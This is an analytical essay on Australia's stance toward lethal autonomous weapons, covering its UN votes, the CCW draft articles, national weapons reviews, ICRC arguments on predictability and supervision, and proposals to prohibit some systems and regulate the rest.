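In August 2021 Defence told Josh Wilson, a member of parliament, that an attempt to ban autonomous weapons "or to otherwise agree on a new legal framework" was premature. Read literally, the reply opposed new regulation as well as a ban. McNabb (2021) quotes it in *Australia's Position on Autonomous Weapons Inadequate; Time for Clearer Policy* and objects to it on behalf of SafeGround. The reply did not fully explain Australia's position. According to The Strategist, Australia said at a roundtable at the Australian National University in March 2021 that it had a core interest in developing AI that could reduce risks and in fielding defensive autonomous systems, an interest that an agreed definition would not remove.

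Two years later Australia and several allies sponsored the *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The US Government has explained that the articles are meant to spell out how existing rules apply to these weapons, so their prohibitions mostly cover things the law already forbids. Australia was still a sponsor in 2025, when Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* also listed Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland as sponsors.

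Australia appears more open to new rules in its votes at the United Nations. It voted for the first resolution on autonomous weapons, which a General Assembly committee approved in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Computer Weekly (2023). The Assembly adopted the next one in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) records Australia in favour. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), so Australia went further than some of the states that sponsor the draft articles with it. In December 2025 the vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Since only 13 states opposed that resolution or abstained,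 Australia very probably supported it too.

None of these three votes committed Australia to a treaty. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the 2025 resolution asked the CCW to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiations". SafeGround, which opposes the government's policy, also says that Australia was among the states that sought to narrow the 2024 resolution before voting for it. It doesn't describe what Australia wanted to remove, but states often try to narrow a resolution before voting for it, because they have less reason to oppose a text they have weakened.

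Australian Foreign Minister Penny Wong made her promise about life and death in September 2025, in her *Statement to the UN Security Council Open Debate* (2025). She had just warned about AI in nuclear weapons and uncrewed systems and said that AI could not be held accountable. She then called for rules, norms and standards but not for a treaty, and the one UN resolution she endorsed concerned military AI in general. Seven weeks earlier, the Australian Government had told the UN that "other forums" were the right place to discuss autonomous weapons. Wong's promise can therefore be read as a statement of principle that does not change Australia's position on a treaty.

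In February 2026 Byrne still counted Australia and its AUKUS partners among the "small handful" of countries that reject the need for a new treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the seven states that proposed negotiating a binding instrument before the November conference. It does not name Australia among the main opponents either. Most likely, Australia would now accept an international instrument that restates existing law, preferably a non-binding one, but does not support a treaty that goes further.

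### Reviews that differ and stay secret

In a paper for CCW delegates in April 2016, the campaign group Article 36 argued against relying on national reviews. Only a state that wants an autonomous weapon reviews it. That state has no duty to tell anyone about the review, and other states have no formal way to object. Reviewers also apply different law, since only some consider human rights law or likely changes in the law. Two countries could therefore review the same drone and reach opposite conclusions without knowing it.

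Publishing the reviews would help less than one might expect, because even a published review sets no legal standard for other states. The group also points out that calls for openness have mostly concerned procedures, although the results would show where states set limits. At the expert meetings Australia has convened since 2023, governments seem to have described how they review weapons but not which ones they have refused.

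The group also objects that reviews can come too late. A state can keep developing the technology until it decides to hold a review, and by then the review may be a narrow legal check on a purchase the government has already chosen. Each approval also makes the next one easier. The same problem arises with rifle bullets that are each only slightly worse than the last, but here the gradual change is in how much people decide.

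Australia's best reply is that even if states banned weapons that operate without meaningful human control, each government's lawyers would still decide, mostly in secret, whether a particular weapon fell under the ban. The landmine treaty avoids much of this difficulty because a soldier can usually recognise an anti-personnel mine by looking at it. But a drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that doesn't may differ only in a software setting. A treaty would make national decisions much more alike if it used specific terms, such as a ban on attacking people, than if it used phrases that states already interpret differently.

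This reply weakens the argument for a vaguely worded treaty, but it does not show that reviews are enough on their own. Article 36 also argues that a treaty would improve reviews, because reviewers would know what a group of states had already declared illegal. Australian practice supports this, since the lawyers reach their quickest and firmest answers when a treaty bans a weapon outright.

The group's research with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic also suggested ways to improve reviews without a ban. The researchers looked at how governments regulate medicines, pesticides, nuclear power and less-lethal police weapons, all of which involve uncertain risks to people. Useful features included independent enforcement bodies, automatic re-examination when new evidence of harm appears, and clear political accountability for the outcome. Australia could adopt any of these without waiting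 for the Geneva talks. The group's main complaint would remain, though, because even a very good Australian review doesn't bind anyone else.

### What nobody can know before launch

The most useful working paper for critics of advance control to cite is CCW/GGE.1/2019/WP.7, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) submitted in August 2019, five months after Australia presented its system. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) draws on a June 2018 meeting of independent experts and on experience with civilian machines such as industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars.

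It distinguishes reliability from predictability, which people often confuse. Reliability is how often a system fails, and predictability is how well someone can tell what it will do in particular circumstances. The uncrewed boat in the earlier example has a known reliability, since its software mistakes one civilian vessel in 200 for a warship. Its predictability is much worse, because the commander can't know which ships it will attack.

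The ICRC further distinguishes two kinds of unpredictability. A user may know how a system works but not what will happen, because the surroundings trigger its actions. In this broad sense, every autonomous system is unpredictable to some degree, even a simple mine. Machine learning adds a second kind, because the user often cannot know how the system turns an image into a decision. Better engineering could reduce the second kind, but the commander still would not know in advance who will sail through the strait on a given day.

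Part of the reply in favour of Australia's model comes from the same paper. Limits on an autonomous weapon's task, surroundings, duration of use and area of operation make the consequences more predictable, and several of Australia's nine stages of control are meant to set such limits. Australia also told the CCW in 2018 that unpredictable systems have no military utility, which gives its commanders a reason to insist on limits.

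However, the ICRC doesn't accept that such limits are sufficient. It calls human supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon, "absolute minimum requirements". Effective supervision needs a person who understands the situation, enough time to act, and a way to reach the weapon. A receiver for a recall signal would give headquarters a way to reach the boat and, on a long patrol, probably enough time. But the boat transmits nothing, so headquarters wouldn't know what it was about to attack and could hardly ever use the signal to save a ferry.

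The ICRC doubted that forces could use autonomous weapons lawfully in "all but the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments". A defender of the boat could argue that an empty stretch of sea is one of these simple environments. But the ICRC wants states to agree on the boundary, whereas under Australia's system of control each state decides for itself where the boundary lies.

### The decision to kill

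Better prediction would not satisfy many opponents. SafeGround argues that delegating decisions over life and death to machines "crosses a moral red line", because a machine cannot understand the value of a human life and a weapon that targets people reduces them to data. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called fully autonomous weapons morally repugnant. The Strategist quotes the late legal scholar Christof Heyns, who said that with autonomous weapons "the weapon may now become the warrior".

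Making a process more careful cannot answer this kind of objection. A gun that never mistook a farmer for an attacker would still select and kill the attacker without any person having considered him. McNabb makes a related complaint about Defence's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which offers ways to reduce a project's ethical risks but, he says, does not mention this problem.

Supporters of distributed control can answer that the commander who sends the boat decides to sink enemy warships in that strait, just as an artillery officer decides to shell a trench without seeing who is in it. Software has no intentions, so it cannot make a decision in the moral sense, and the decision must belong to the people who built and launched it. Supporters can also cite Defence, which told Wilson in 2021 that autonomous weapons might save lives by reducing casualties and collateral damage. If so,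 a government that refused them on principle would have to explain that choice to the families of people whom a more accurate weapon would have spared.

Both sides of this argument have a gap. Nobody has yet shown that autonomous weapons reduce civilian deaths in real fighting, and the claim that they do depends on error rates that governments don't publish. The artillery officer, unlike the boat's commander, at least has a particular target in mind.

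SafeGround's proposed treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that people cannot meaningfully control. This leaves a gap, because a boat that attacks warships targets an object and so might escape the first prohibition, even though the attack could kill 200 sailors aboard. The best defence of the distinction is practical. A warship is a lawful target because of its type, which changes slowly, but a soldier can become unlawful to attack within seconds by surrendering or being wounded. Software that targets people therefore has to make the judgements it is worst at.

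SafeGround reports a survey of cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy that gives a little evidence of what Australian officers think. The cadets were less willing to deploy with autonomous systems in scenarios with less human control. They may have been thinking more of their own safety than of ethics, but the result is still awkward for a policy that depends on officers accepting responsibility for what these machines do.

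Wong's sentence puts the Australian government closer to the campaigners' position than its diplomacy does, unless the decision she meant is only the order to launch. Almost any autonomous weapon would satisfy that rule, because somebody always switches it on, so it would be an odd rule to announce to the Security Council.

### Whether life-cycle language delays a treaty

Campaigners also suspect that discussion of reviews and life cycles postpones binding rules. The campaign group Article 36 warned in 2016 that improving national reviews as a first step would take much time and effort and divert resources from a collective agreement. Before the November 2026 conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate. The organisations argued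 that without a mandate the talks would keep stalling while armed forces continued to research and deploy the weapons. The conference agreed to two more years of work on an instrument whose legal status was undecided.

McNabb writes that at the expert group's meeting in September 2021, the Australian delegation made constructive suggestions about surface changes but rejected proposals to limit autonomy. SafeGround adds that Australia insists on the CCW as the only place to discuss autonomous weapons, even though the CCW decides by consensus.

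The timing doesn't prove the campaigners' case. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding rules in 2026, and under the consensus rule any one of them could have stopped a treaty even if Australia had never written about life cycles. The CCW has also been slow on matters unrelated to Australia. According to Anews, procedural disputes prevented the same conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing convention.

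Article 36 seems to have become more willing to work with the Geneva texts. Its *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* (2025) describes the chair's draft, which already included much life-cycle language, as an opportunity to develop agreement on the rules that a treaty needs. States could take the same elements to a different forum if the CCW fails. The life-cycle language therefore probably does not cause the delay, but it makes delay easier to defend, because governments can point to real work on reviews and training when asked why they will not negotiate.

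If the CCW reaches 2028 without an agreement, Australia's next step would be a fair test of why it supports the CCW. Considering another route would suggest that it saw the CCW as the best way to get rules, while asking for a new mandate would suggest that it likes the CCW because nothing binding can come out of it.

### The case for controlling the whole process

Some of Australia's 2018 reasons for calling a ban premature have held up better than others. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text that defines these weapons. The argument that nobody knows what a ban would cover is therefore much weaker. States have also banned weapons before using them widely. Participants at the 2021 roundtable mentioned blinding lasers, which Australia agreed to ban.

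Defining autonomous weapons still doesn't settle which of them to ban. Air defences that shoot down rockets on their own have protected towns for years, and a state that signed a ban on everything in the definition might have to switch them off. A workable ban can need detailed exemptions, like the long technical one in the cluster munitions treaty. Such exemptions would be harder to write for software that changes with every update, and they would go out of date sooner.

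The more important argument for distributed control is that control at the trigger is often poor. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch researcher who has studied military targeting, argued that people in the debate picture one operator facing one weapon. She said that in an actual air campaign many people share control, much as Sanders describes it in Australian targeting. A rule that requires only a person at the last moment could therefore permit an attack in which that person understood nothing. Ekelhof's account explains well where control lies today, but it does not show that a force can remove the last person without loss.

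The Red Cross's paper supports part of the point. It says that operator supervision "is not a panacea" because of automation bias, poor awareness of the situation, and the way a machine can act as a moral buffer between people and their actions.

The figures below continue the invented example of the boat in the busy strait and compare early and late control by how many wrong attacks the commander should expect.

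| Patrol | Nobody approves attacks | Operator stops 1 wrong attack in 10 | Operator stops 9 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five days | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Twelve hours | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Shortening the patrol protects civilians as well as a very good operator does, and far better than an operator who approves nearly everything. A treaty that required only that a person approve each attack could therefore permit the five-day patrol with the tired operator and forbid the much safer 12-hour patrol with no operator. This is the best argument for looking at the whole process.

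The bottom right-hand figure supports the other side. A short patrol with a good operator is ten times safer than either measure alone, provided that the operator and the software make different mistakes. Early limits also make the operator better at her job, because she has fewer proposals to consider and more time for each. She can also react to things that no plan included, such as a ceasefire or a lifeboat. The table shows that early control is valuable, but it does not support Australia's 2019 claim that early control makes late control unnecessary.

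Involving an operator has a military disadvantage, since the boat would have to break its radio silence. A government may decide that secrecy is worth the extra risk to civilians, but the phrase "sufficient control" tends to obscure the fact that it is choosing how much danger to accept.

### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

Few of the main participants in this debate now ask for a ban on every autonomous weapon. The ICRC asked states to set limits in 2019 and recommended new binding rules in May 2021. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, repeated the call for a binding instrument in August 2026, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). In its November statement, quoted by Anews, the ICRC wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target humans, and to restrict the development and use of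 all others.

SafeGround's model has the same two parts and adds a general duty to maintain meaningful human control. It would prohibit weapons if people cannot limit where and for how long they are used, or cannot predict or understand what triggers them. For the remaining weapons it proposes positive obligations covering decisions, technology and operations. New Zealand's disarmament minister had already spoken in 2021 of an instrument "prohibiting and regulating" unacceptable systems. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), the conference's Swiss president expects the new mandate to help settle which weapons to ban and which to permit under regulation.

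The table shows what the Red Cross's version would do by applying it to weapons discussed so far. The sorting is an interpretation, because the ICRC has not ruled on these examples.

| Weapon | Probable result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gun that guards a base by itself | Prohibited | It targets people |
| Drone that changes its own recognition software in flight | Probably prohibited | Nobody can say beforehand how it will behave |
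| Uncrewed boat on a five-day patrol in a busy strait | Restricted, and in this form probably refused | Too long, too many civilians and no effective supervision |
| Uncrewed boat in empty water for 12 hours | Restricted, possibly allowed | Depends on whether somebody can intervene |
| Supervised defence against rockets | Allowed with limits | Its targets are objects, and people can watch and stop it |

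Copeland's functional review could approve the gun for a fenced desert base if tests showed that it recognised surrender well enough. The ICRC's proposal would prohibit it whatever the tests showed. The draft articles that Australia sponsors are based on existing law, so they would presumably leave the decision to the reviewer. The ICRC's proposal would therefore prohibit some weapons that a lawyer might otherwise find lawful, and the articles presumably would not. The two proposals can still look alike, because Stop Killer Robots has described a revised version of the articles as a combination of prohibitions and other measures.

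A ban that forbids some lawful uses would lose their benefits. The desert gun might have protected soldiers from being killed on guard duty without endangering civilians. States accepted a similar loss when they gave up anti-personnel mines, which some forces could have laid and fenced responsibly, because a rule with exceptions for careful armies would have been hard to police and easy for careless ones to invoke. The same reasoning has some force here, since outsiders cannot inspect the gun's test results but could at least learn that a country's guns fire on people by themselves.

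A state can support the two-part proposal and keep its national reviews. New Zealand sent experts to the 2024 Sydney meeting on reviewing autonomous weapons and joined the call for binding negotiations in 2026. Its government evidently considers the two compatible.

### A system of control as the regulating half

If states agreed to prohibit some weapons, they would still need a way to regulate the others, and Australia's nine stages are one of the more complete descriptions of how to do so. The limits that the ICRC wants on task, surroundings, time and area fit in the stage where commanders set a weapon's parameters. SafeGround's technological obligations fit in design and testing, and its operational ones in training and the rules on using force. A state that already runs such a system would have little to add.

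The stages would have to change from a description into duties. Byrne complains that the system of control "does not address requirements" for human control in the design and use of weapons. Her complaint is a little too broad, because some stages contain legal requirements, such as the review itself. It is right about the rest, since the stages still lack the standards that Sanders asked for. For the system to serve as the regulating half, a treaty would need to settle at least four matters that Australia now settles for itself:

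- which limits every state must set before it uses an autonomous weapon, and whether it may leave any of them open
- when a person must be able to see what the weapon is about to do and stop it
- what evidence a state needs before it uses a weapon in a new place
- what a state must tell the others

The last item would be the most uncomfortable for Australia, and perhaps the most useful. Members of the landmine treaty must report each year on matters such as the mines they still hold and those they have destroyed. A similar annual report on autonomous weapons could give the number of reviews, their outcomes, and the kinds of target the state permits. Each of the nine stages ought to produce a document, so Australia should be better able than most states to write one.

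There are reasons to doubt that distributed control can take the place of a ban. A treaty that only required each state to have a system of control would let every government certify itself, which would be compatible with Russia's preference for national methods. States without many lawyers or engineers might also struggle to run a nine-stage system like Australia's, though a state that can't test an autonomous weapon properly perhaps should not buy one. Stricter duties would help, but the states most likely to use these weapons carelessly may never join, and a treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would leave out some of the leading developers. The landmine ban has the same weakness, but Australia has still kept to it.

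The system is worse suited to prohibiting weapons. Its stages are for making an autonomous weapon lawful and safe, and none of them requires anyone to ask whether Australia should refuse a weapon that passes every test. The government could add that question to the opening stage, on law and policy, and answer it with a national rule, for example that no Australian weapon may attack a person unless an operator has approved that attack. The rule would give Wong's sentence a definite meaning. The objection that a treaty is premature would not apply, because Australia would not need other countries' consent.

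A national rule would be easy for a later government to reverse, and it would not bind an enemy. Byrne thinks the AUKUS partners would gain from shared rules, because each may interpret the law differently while they build weapons together. Researchers who gave evidence to the Parliament of Australia also wanted Defence to do more, along with its allies, to regulate autonomous weapons. Until the partners agree, an Australian officer on a joint operation might have to decline to use a gun that American lawyers had approved, as she already must with cluster munitions.
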